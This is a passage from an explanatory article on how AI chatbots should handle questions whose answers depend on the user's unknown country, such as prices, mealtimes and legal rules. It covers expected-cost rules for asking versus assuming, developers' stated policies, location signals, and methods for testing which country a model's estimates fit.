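The case for adapting is very strong for conventions such as currency and units, because nearly everyone in a country shares them. A model can rely on a stated country, and usually on a clue such as a phone number or a local shop. A wrong guess about kilometres does little harm, but a model that infers the wrong country from a name could give someone an emergency number that does not work.

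Prices depend on where a person is buying, so ethnicity and family origin are irrelevant. A user in Toronto with a Korean name needs Toronto rents in Canadian dollars. Adapting to a city the user has stated is simply being accurate, though a stated country is a weaker guide because rents vary so much within it. The stereotyping objection becomes serious when a model also assumes what the user can afford, for example by suggesting only cheap flats to someone from a poor country.

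The right answer to a question about habits depends on whose habits are relevant. Someone in Spain who is inviting Spanish guests to a meal needs to know when people there usually eat, so the typical time answers the question even if the host eats at a different time. If the same person asks for a daily reminder to start cooking, the reminder should fit when they eat themselves. The country's average is then only a first guess, which is fairly good when mealtimes differ between countries by hours and nearly worthless when they differ by minutes. A guess based on the user's name is even less reliable, and anything the user has said about their own routine should override both.

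The objection is strongest for amounts that depend on one person's circumstances, such as what an hour of waiting is worth or what salary to request. A low figure can cost the user money without the user learning why the model gave it. Stating the country does not remove the problem, because the models that valued an hour at much less in Africa than in Europe were given the country. A user who states a country reveals the local currency and something about local wages, but not what they earn or how much they mind waiting.

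## What should a model do when the answer depends on an unknown country?

If someone asks "How much do groceries cost for a week?" without indicating where they live, any single figure will be wrong for most of the world. A model has five main alternatives to giving its default answer without comment.

| Option | What it costs the user |
|---|---|
| Answer for the likeliest country and name it | A few extra words to read. Users elsewhere have to notice the country and write back. |
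| Ask for the country | An extra message and a delay for everyone, including users whom the default would have suited. |
| List answers for several countries | More to read. Users whose country is missing still have no answer. |
| Use a setting that the user chose earlier | Almost nothing at the time, but the user has to share the information and update it after a move. |
| Look the figure up | A longer wait. The model still needs to know which country to search for. |

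A list of answers helps only if it names the country for each one. A range such as "Dinner is usually between 16:30 and 21:30" is true of both Norway and Spain, but it wouldn't help anyone in either country choose a time.

### When is it worth asking?

A model can choose between asking and answering by comparing their average costs. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest answer suits the user, *L* the cost to a user who gets an answer for the wrong country, and *q* the cost of a question. All the costs below are invented, and the units could be minutes of the user's time. If the model answers without mentioning a country:

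**average cost of a silent answer = (1 − p) × L**

Asking for the country is better when the expected loss from answering without asking is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose the most likely country has a probability of 0.7, and the loss is 10 for assuming the wrong country and 1 for asking. Answering without asking then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the model should ask. If the loss for a wrong country is only 2, the expected loss is 0.6, so the model should answer and state its assumption. The two options are equal when the loss for a wrong country is about 3.3.

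A model should judge an answer by how likely it is to be right, which can be much more likely than the user living in any one country. A model that can't tell whether a user lives in France, Kenya or Brazil can still be confident that the user measures distances in kilometres.

The model's own probability estimate is a poor source for *p*. In the audit by Wang and Suresh, models that had to give one answer in English chose American law far more often than the US share of English speakers would justify. If a model treats a country as 95 per cent likely when the true figure is 70 per cent, it will estimate the expected loss from a silent answer at 0.5 instead of 3 and won't ask. A developer would do better to estimate *p* from where its users are.

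Asking also becomes more worthwhile in a long conversation, because one reply can settle many later questions. When assuming the wrong country carries a penalty of 2, answering one question without asking has a lower expected penalty than asking (0.6 against 1). If the user then asks a second question that depends on the country, the expected penalty for not asking rises to 1.2, so asking once at the start would have been better. This assumes that the model keeps using the country, which the models in CAPRI did not always do.

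An average also doesn't show how the burden is shared among users. If the model in the example never asks which country the user is in, the same 30 per cent of users repeatedly get wrong answers, whereas if it always asks, every user has the small inconvenience of answering a question. When the two averages are close, this difference is a good reason to ask.

### Naming the assumed country

Naming the country gives users a chance to correct a wrong guess, but only if they notice it. Let *s* be the cost of reading the extra words, *n* the share of wrongly placed users who notice and correct the model, and *c* the cost of making the correction:

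**average cost of a stated assumption = s + (1 − p) × [n × c + (1 − n) × L]**

The table keeps *p* at 0.7 and the cost of a question at 1, with assumed costs of 0.1 for the extra words and 1 for a correction.

| What the model does | Average cost if a wrong country costs 10 | Average cost if a wrong country costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers silently | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Asks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| States its assumption, and half of the wrongly placed users notice | 1.75 | 0.55 |
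| States its assumption, and 90 per cent of them notice | 0.67 | 0.43 |

When mistakes carry a small penalty, stating the assumption is always better than asking, and it is better than answering without stating it if at least a third of the users whose country was guessed wrong notice. When a mistake carries a penalty of 10, stating the assumption is better than asking only if about 78 per cent or more of them notice. The choice when mistakes are serious therefore depends heavily on how attentively people read. Wang and Suresh did not measure this, and they call for studies of whether such labels help multilingual users spot a mismatch.

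The wording probably matters too. A sentence like "In the United States, a family of four spends about $300 a week" is hard to misread. Readers can easily miss a footnote about regional variation, and a Canadian who does read it still won't know whether the figure is in US or Canadian dollars.

### Advice for questions about law and public services

Mistakes do the most harm when people act on rules that don't apply to them. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI-generated tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes describing chatbots that used another country's law and missed employment tribunal deadlines.

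When the answer depends on an unknown country, they recommend that a model explain that the rules vary and ask where the user is. If it has to answer before it knows, it should briefly compare a few countries. A reply that covers only one country should name that country at the start. If the user has already named a place, the model should apply only the rules there. It should treat the language of the question as only a weak sign of where the user is.

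Wang and Suresh also warn against asking too often. Frequent questions slow a conversation down and can burden newcomers, international students and multilingual users who don't yet know the official terms. Long comparisons of several countries are hard to read. But the users burdened by questions also often lose most when a model silently assumes a country, since someone new to a country is less likely to recognise that an answer describes the wrong one.

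Part of this burden depends on how the model words its question. A user can answer "Which country are you in?" without knowing the official terms needed to answer "Which jurisdiction governs your employment contract?" Wang and Suresh present their advice as proposals that still need testing on models and with users.

Their advice to ask which country the user is in suits everyday quantities less well, because mistakes usually do less harm. A user who misses a tribunal deadline may lose the case, while a host who invites guests an hour early has to serve more snacks before the meal.

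### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states almost the same rule in words. It instructs the model to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". Before asking, the model should try to fill the gap from context, files or a web search. It should usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

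In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first counts as a violation. In another example, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. The model should ask whether they mean the team in San Francisco, New York or Japan, or cover all three. If its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco team, it can answer for that team without asking.

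The expected-cost rule plausibly explains the difference. Rochester, New York, is much larger than the other Rochester, and a reader can see at once which city the answer is about. It is less clear which Giants team is meant, and a full roster is a lot to read if it is for the wrong team.

OpenAI also tells its models to use round numbers, words such as "about" and sometimes ranges when they are unsure of a figure. Its example is the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, which has one true value that nobody knows exactly. A range given because the model doesn't know the user's country is different, because each user has a definite local answer and the range doesn't show which value applies to them.

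Sometimes a model has nobody to ask which country is meant. When a developer's program sends a request to translate code and accepts only code in return, OpenAI wants the model to make a sensible assumption and record it in a comment. A program that collects price estimates could have the model return the assumed country and currency with each figure.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, leaves more to the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". It gives no numerical threshold or rule about countries.

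Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains more specific instructions. It collects the system prompts, the text a company places before a user's conversation, for Claude's website and mobile apps. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and to ask first only if a request is "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information". If a tool can look up the person's location, the model should use it before asking.

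These two Anthropic documents could lead to different replies about a week's groceries. The request is ambiguous, which is a reason to ask which country the user means, but the model could also name a country and estimate a figure for it. The choice depends largely on whether the country counts as a minor detail. It is minor for an oven temperature, which a model can give in two units, but not for a rent.

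### Stated policy and tested behaviour

None of these documents shows what the models actually do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely OpenAI's models follow 225 clauses of the company's policy, using 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. Overall pass rates ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87 per cent.

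These rates are weak evidence of how models handle an unknown country. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe describe it as a low-resolution view. They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations do not reflect how often each situation arises in real use. A model could pass 87 per cent of the conversations and still give American prices to everyone who asks in English. In the *WILDSEEK* study of real questions, which is more relevant, roughly a tenth of replies presented American information as if it applied everywhere.

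### What chatbots can learn about a user's location

A chatbot often has information about where a user is, even if the user hasn't mentioned it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use the user's IP address to estimate their country, state or city. Users can also share their device's more precise location, but this is off by default. If memory is on, ChatGPT may also use saved facts, such as the user's home city, when it writes a search query.

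These sources can conflict or be out of date. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can affect the estimated location, and that saved location information may influence results. Someone who told ChatGPT they lived in San Francisco and has since moved to Lisbon may need to correct that saved memory before asking about rents.

Other companies pass on less. DuckDuckGo's chat service, Duck.ai, offers access to other companies' models. It gives those models the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from the IP address. Users can also share their approximate city, but this is off by default.

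Knowing the user's time zone is enough for an oven temperature but often not for a price. Central European Time covers both Spain and Poland, where rents and mealtimes differ. The usual computer name for a time zone, such as "Europe/Madrid", would give the model a better clue.

Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* lists the time zone, country and language among the details sent with each request to ChatGPT through an Apple device, while the IP address stays hidden. The same model could therefore answer the same question differently on a phone, on a website or through a developer's API. OpenAI says apps connected to ChatGPT may also receive the user's language, region and time-zone settings and an approximate location.

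A setting the user has chosen is better evidence than a location inferred from an IP address, but one setting can't serve every purpose. An American who lives in Berlin may want recipes in Fahrenheit and rents in euros. Separate settings for units and place of residence would handle this, and neither needs to depend on the language the user writes in.

### Can changes to the model remove the problem?

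A model can get the missing country from settings or by asking the user. Researchers have also tried to make models better at using cues or to teach them more about each place. The table separates their results on quantities from those on other cultural questions.

| Change | Results for quantities | Results for other cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to infer the country first | Models choose local units and currencies more often; CAPRI did not score the size of the estimate | Time and quantity words vary more between countries, but not necessarily as local usage does |
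| Let the model search or retrieve documents | Errors in national statistics fall sharply; everyday prices remain largely untested | Mixed effects on questions about daily life |
| Steer the model's internal activity | No separate results | More local answers, though the gain was small in one experiment |
| Train on local examples | No separate results | A modest gain on questions about film scenes |

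Inferring the country first helps when the conversation contains a cue. Without one, the model would probably infer its usual default, but the step could still be useful if the model named that country in its reply so the user could correct it.

Search has a similar limit, because a query about "average rent" with no place name can return pages about anywhere. Search is most useful once the model has a country to include in the query.

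Local training data can change what a model assumes by default. For *Pragyaan*, Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues (2025) created 22,500 instruction-tuning examples in ten Indian languages and 100,000 preference examples, which teach a model what answers people prefer. They took English questions and answers from existing collections or had a model write new ones. A model then translated them, and annotators corrected the language and adapted the content to India where appropriate.

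Translation alone would have left many foreign answers in place. The researchers note that an English dataset might include thyme or rosemary as a garden herb, where many Indians would expect holy basil, mint or curry leaves. This fits the drift towards American and British answers that Han and colleagues saw when they tuned a model on translated examples.

The annotators worked with three levels of Indian context:

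- a general question with a general answer, such as a request for breakfast ideas that gets pancakes, cereal, toast and scrambled eggs
- the same general question with an Indian answer, such as *idli*, *dosa*, *paratha* and *poha*
- a question that mentions India, with an Indian answer

Training a model on general questions with Indian answers teaches it to assume India when the user names no country. If the questions mention India, the model learns about Indian life without changing its default country. Developers need to decide which they want. An Indian default suits most people who write in an Indian language, but not someone in Dubai who asks in that language what a flat there costs.

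The pancakes and cereal are a typical North American breakfast, though Rachamalla and colleagues call them "culturally neutral". Training on them could strengthen the default that the other examples are meant to change.

None of the dataset's 56 task categories is specifically about prices, distances or durations, and the researchers describe their small trial as a test of following instructions. It is therefore unclear whether similar data would improve everyday estimates. Such data seems more promising for mealtimes and units than for prices, because a model trained on this year's price of milk will still give that price after it rises.

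### Four requests

If a user asks what temperature to roast a chicken at, the model should answer at once and give both units, as in "about 200 °C (400 °F)". The second number takes almost no time to read, and the pair suits nearly every electric oven in the world, so asking which country the user is in would be more trouble than it's worth. The model should always include the unit, because a chicken roasted at 200 °F would still be far from cooked when the user expected it to be ready.

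**How much should I budget for food each week?** The most likely country might suit only 40 per cent of users, and a bad budget might be five times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. Assuming that country without saying so would then be three times as bad, on average, as asking. The model should ask for the country and the number of people in the household in one message, because it needs both to suggest a budget.

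Even then, a model shouldn't rely on memory alone, since reasoning did not improve models' estimates of local food prices in the tests by Bui and colleagues. It would be safer for the model to search for a recent local figure, round it, and give its date.

**How late can I call someone in the evening?** The answer depends on the country of the person being called, so the caller's location setting may be misleading. Someone in Madrid calling Oslo should go by Norwegian habits.

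The model can still answer without asking, because calling earlier than necessary does little harm, while calling too late may wake a family. The best reply is a cautious hour that would be acceptable in most places, even if it isn't the most likely local limit. The model might suggest calling before about 20:00 in the other person's time zone, and add that people in some countries accept later calls. The choice of 20:00 is a judgement, because time-use diaries record when people eat and sleep but not when they mind getting a call. If the user mentions a Spanish friend, the model can point out that many people in Spain are at dinner soon after 21:00.

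"How much does a wedding cost?" is the request with the strongest case for asking the user which country they mean. Prices differ between countries, and so do weddings, which may last a few hours or several days. If the most likely country is right for 30 per cent of users and a wrong figure carries a penalty of 10, an answer that assumes that country without saying so has an average penalty of 7.

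The model should ask where the wedding will take place, not where the user lives, because many people who live abroad marry in their home country. It should also ask roughly how many guests will come and how long the celebrations will last. Asking about the length avoids the stereotype of assuming a three-day wedding because the user has an Indian name.

The user needn't wait for a first reply of some use. OpenAI recommends asking and starting work at the same time where possible, and part of this answer is the same everywhere:

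**total cost = fixed costs + number of guests × cost per guest**

The model can explain that the venue, clothes and music are mostly fixed costs, while food and drink rise with the number of guests. The user can then start on the guest list, and the model can add local prices once the user gives the location.

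## How can one test which country a model's estimates fit?

A model that answers in euros may still be giving American prices, so a test of which country it assumes by default has to record the size of each estimate as well as the unit. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately, and a tester could combine them.

### Choosing and asking the questions

The best quantities to test differ a lot between countries and have good local data, such as food prices, rents and mealtimes. Phone prices are of little use because they are similar everywhere. It also helps to ask a few questions with the same answer everywhere, such as the number of hours in three days, because a model that gets those wrong in Amharic has trouble with the language, regardless of what it knows about Ethiopia.

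Each question needs a version with no cue, one that implies a country and one that names it. For a question about a haircut, the version that implies Spain could include a phone number beginning with +34. The cue shouldn't contain a unit or a price, because the model could copy it without inferring the country. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, adding explicit cultural context changed performance by more than 10 per cent in most of the models, so the versions can give quite different results.

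The tester should also vary language and country separately, for example by asking about Spain in Spanish, English and Turkish, and asking in Spanish about Spain, Mexico and the United States. If the estimated price of a haircut in Spain rises when the question is in English, the language is affecting the estimate. In the version without a cue, the language still hints at a country.

The wording of the questions must not indicate a country. Mor-Lan and colleagues told LocQA's annotators to avoid phrases such as "your country", which suggest a human respondent or a particular place. Questions about prices need extra care in translation, because asking in Portuguese for an answer in *reais* indicates Brazil.

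LocQA collected one reply per question in each language. With 20 replies, an answer that the model gives a fifth of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of never appearing. A test with 40 quantities, ten countries, five languages, three wordings and 20 replies per prompt would need 252,000 replies, which is a lot for a small research group, though Tonneau and colleagues used far more.

### Why prices need a logarithmic scale

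Suppose an item costs 4.00 in country A and 1.00 in country B, converted to one currency at the market exchange rate. (Converting at purchasing power parity would remove much of the difference the test is meant to detect.) The model estimates the price at 2.83 when the prompt gives no cue about the country.

On an ordinary scale, 2.83 is 61 per cent of the way from B's price to A's. But that scale treats prices oddly. An estimate of 2.00 is double B's price and half of A's, so it should be in the middle, yet the ordinary scale puts it only a third of the way up. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios:

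**position = ln(estimate ÷ price in B) ÷ ln(price in A ÷ price in B)**

Here, ln(2.83) ÷ ln(4) = 0.75, so the estimate is three-quarters of the way from B to A. Durations also need logarithms if they range from hours to days, but clock times don't, because the gap between 18:30 and 21:00 is just 150 minutes.

A position of 0.75 could come from inaccurate estimates of A's prices, so it doesn't show that the model gives A a weight of 0.75. If the model also gives 2.83 when the question names A, its default matches its estimate for A, and the error is in that estimate. The tester should therefore compare the default with the model's own estimates for each named country as well as with the real prices.

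The estimate might also fit a third country, C, where the item costs 2.83. It takes several prices to rule that out. The last row of this invented example gives the typical factor by which the model's estimates miss each country's prices, calculated from the average size of the logarithmic errors.

| Item | Model, no cue | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.83 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
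| Haircut | 26.00 | 32.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| Bus ticket | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Typical error | | × 1.25 | × 3.2 | × 1.9 |

C matches the sandwich exactly, but A fits best overall. Three items are still too few, and 30 groceries would be less informative than 30 unrelated items, because a country with expensive bread tends to have expensive cheese. A mixture of food, rents, wages and mealtimes would separate countries better. Some countries will still be too similar to tell apart, and the result should then be a group of countries. LocQA handles a related problem by subtracting the matches expected from shared answers alone.

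The comparison should also include many countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were asked to answer a values survey as a "typical person", their replies fell in the Catholic European part of a map of world values. A comparison with only the United States and China could not have shown this.

### Asking for a distribution instead of one number

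Repeated sampling may reveal little about an instruction-tuned model, which can give the same answer every time while still giving other countries some weight. The tester can instead ask for a probability distribution. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, tried three ways of doing this with 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes:

- The model chooses a type of curve and gives its parameters.
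- It gives the values below which it expects the truth to fall with a probability of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent.
- It gives a best guess and a standard deviation.

For prices, the natural curve is a log-normal, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Asking a model for the curve's parameters directly invites mistakes. To set a median of $30, the model has to enter ln(30), or about 3.4. If it enters 30, the median becomes about ten trillion dollars, an error the researchers warn about in their instructions. Asking for percentiles avoids this problem, and Renda and colleagues found that the choice of method made no important difference to the results.

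To score a distribution, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

**CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − step(x))² dx**

F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and step(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. A lower score is better, and a confident prediction scores better than an unsure one only when the estimate is good. Suppose two models predict a price with bell curves on a logarithmic scale, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.4. If both are centred on the true price, the narrow curve scores 0.02 and the wide one 0.09. If both centres are 0.5 too high, or 65 per cent too high in price, the narrow curve scores 0.44 and the wide one 0.31.

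Renda and colleagues also checked calibration. If a model's probabilities are right, a quarter of the true values should fall in each quarter of its distributions. For every family of models they tested, too many of them fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate.

One study compared language models' estimates with averages from small random samples of the real data. The best guess of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, was closer to the truth than the average of five real cases for 74 per cent of the health statistics, 51 per cent of the company finance statistics and 37 per cent of the salary statistics. This comparison would also suit everyday prices, because it would show how many shops someone would have to visit to estimate a price as accurately as the model does.

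OpenEstimate can't show which country a model assumes. Its health data come from a survey of Americans, its salaries from American job adverts, and only its company data extend to other countries. But a tester could use its method to ask for a distribution without naming a country, then score the answer against each country's real figure. A distribution with one peak near American prices and another near Indian prices would be more informative than either price alone. The tester would have to allow distributions with two peaks, since none of OpenEstimate's standard curves for prices has more than one.

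### Is the model's picture of a country too uniform?

Renda and colleagues told the models to describe their uncertainty about an average and to ignore differences between individuals. A check for stereotyping needs to ask the models to describe those differences instead. A model's estimate that the average household spends 100 a week on food may have little uncertainty, even if the model also estimates that many households spend 60 or 160.

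Suppose a model correctly estimates that a typical household spends 100, but its estimates of households' spending have a standard deviation of 0.1 in log units when the real one is 0.4. The estimates put about two-thirds of households between 90 and 111, while about two-thirds actually spend between 67 and 149. The model's spread is a quarter of the real one, so it greatly underestimates how much spending varies across the country.

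To obtain the model's spread, the tester can ask what the households at the 10th and 90th percentiles spend. For a log-normal distribution:

**standard deviation in log units = ln(90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile) ÷ 2.56**

Answers of 88 and 114 give 0.1, while 60 and 167 give 0.4.

Asking a model "What does a household in Kenya spend on food?" a hundred times would not measure how spending varies among Kenyan households, because the replies all describe the same imaginary household. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) gave models one fixed description of each kind of patient, and it warns against comparing the variation in their replies with the variation in a population.

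A tester can also describe many people to the model and ask how each would answer a survey question. Ziaei (2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies*) did this with 10,000 pairs of respondents and questions from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 would mean the model had reproduced the real spread. The most accurate model, which had received extra training on the survey, scored 0.50 overall, 0.11 for Nigeria, and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the countries psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

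A model that gives the most likely answer for each person will show too little spread even if it represents the population well. Ziaei therefore also had the model sample its answers according to their probabilities, but the ratio rose only to 0.51. The most accurate model was right 57.9 per cent of the time. Always giving each country's most common answer would have achieved 63.2 per cent accuracy with no spread within a country, so judging models by accuracy alone favours uniform answers.

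A large spread in a model's answers also does not prove that they reflect how people differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 87 per cent of the human spread but answered only 43 per cent of the questions correctly, so much of its variation may have been error. The standard deviation can also hide the shape of a distribution, for example when urban and rural rents form separate clusters. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) tested whether models reproduce one or several shared cultures within a country. It found that models often showed either no coherent consensus or far too much consensus.

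These studies mostly concern values. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) includes everyday habits and again found that simulated people agree with one another more than real people do. It also shows why a tester should check differences between groups. The model predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the real difference was 0.11 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The model also almost entirely missed a real difference between city residents and people in the surrounding county.

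Models can exaggerate the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 survey respondents per country with each of four open models. When the prompt gave only the country, the countries' answers differed from one another 1.8 to 5 times as much as real people's answers did. With detailed personal profiles, the differences shrank to between 14 and 59 per cent of the real ones. This may be partly because the researchers drew the personal details from the same list for every country.

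Their measure has a blind spot, which they acknowledge: two countries could swap places without changing the score. For prices, a ratio of logarithms avoids this:

**size of the difference = ln(estimate for A ÷ estimate for B) ÷ ln(price in A ÷ price in B)**

With real prices of 4.00 and 1.00, estimates of 2.00 and 1.00 score 0.5, so the model has halved the difference. Estimates of 8.00 and 0.50 score 2, and estimates that swap the two prices score −1.

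### Do models know which countries are alike?

A model that has read little about prices in one country could still guess them well if it knew which other countries were similar. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether models know which countries are similar, across 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method.

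For each subject, the researchers asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. They then calculated how similar the countries' distributions were and summarised the resulting network with two numbers. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns the network contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. Currency should have many patterns and little agreement. Food should also have many patterns, with clusters of countries that share staples and dishes. Religion should have a few patterns that divide countries into blocks.

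The newer models treated each country's cuisine as unique to it, like a currency. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models have learned national dishes as separate labels, without the regional links between them. Larger models were not reliably better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

The human standard behind this result is fairly weak. Eighty people, five from each of 16 regions, ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and their expectations may be wrong. The result also covers only open models with at most 70 billion parameters and questions in English.

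Some evidence suggests that the measure matters in practice. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had scored well on cultural structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than Gemma models did. Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic ranking, although they found the recipes repetitive.

The subjects in MBZUAI's account don't include prices, distances or durations. For those, a tester could use real data instead of people's expectations, by grouping countries with similar prices and checking whether the model's estimates produce the same groups.

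### What can mislead a tester

A multiple-choice question can create a default that the model's own estimate would not show. If the only options for dinner are 18:00 and 21:00, a model that would estimate 19:30 has to choose an earlier or later time. Mor-Lan and colleagues used open questions to avoid this. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) raises a broader doubt about survey-style tests of culture. Their results may reflect the design of the test more than a stable property of the model. Similarity to a country on a few issues also may not extend to others, so a model that gives American prices may not give American mealtimes.

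A small change in wording can greatly affect the magnitude. If He and colleagues had used only the wording to which Mistral Large 3 always answered $25, they would have concluded that the country made no difference to that model's answers.

Old price data can make a model's estimates seem to fit a richer country. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, they are 28 per cent higher after five years. Measured against five-year-old data, a model that correctly gave B's current price would appear to be 18 per cent of the way to A. Stating the year in the question reduces the problem. Exchange rates need a date too. Bui and colleagues used the most favourable monthly rate in 2021 for their GDP questions, which makes the models look slightly better than a fixed rate would.

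Many tests use another model as a judge to mark the replies. A simple program can extract the number and unit from a reply that gives a single price, so a judge is necessary only for longer replies, such as those that list several countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their marking with a second judge model. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 for US bias but only 0.85 for replies that used the United States as a comparison. Two models can also make the same mistake, so people should still check a sample.

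There can be too little local data to check the spread. BLEnD and INDICA each relied on five people per country or region. If five households' spending has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log units, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.24 to 1.15. With 100 households, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.46. Publishing the questions also risks contamination, so the tester should keep some private.

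### What existing benchmarks cover

No published benchmark seems to combine all these parts. The closest ones each leave out something important.

| Test | What it scores | How it indicates the country | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Size of prices, distances and GDP | Always names it | No |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues (LocQA) | Matches with local facts | No cue except language, or names it | No |
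| Miao and colleagues (CAPRI) | Units, and choice of time and quantity words | No cue, implies it or names it | No |
| Renda and colleagues (OpenEstimate) | Distributions for averages | Mostly American data | No |
| Ziaei | Answers to a values survey | Always names it | Yes |

Extending CAPRI to also score the size of each estimate is one way to fill the gap, but many of its questions concern one pictured object, such as the chair in a photograph, and would need a local price for that object. Adding versions that name no country to Bui and colleagues' food-price questions would take less work, because the local prices already exist. This would test only food, mostly staples, so it could show which country's rice prices a model assumes but not which country's rents or dinner times.
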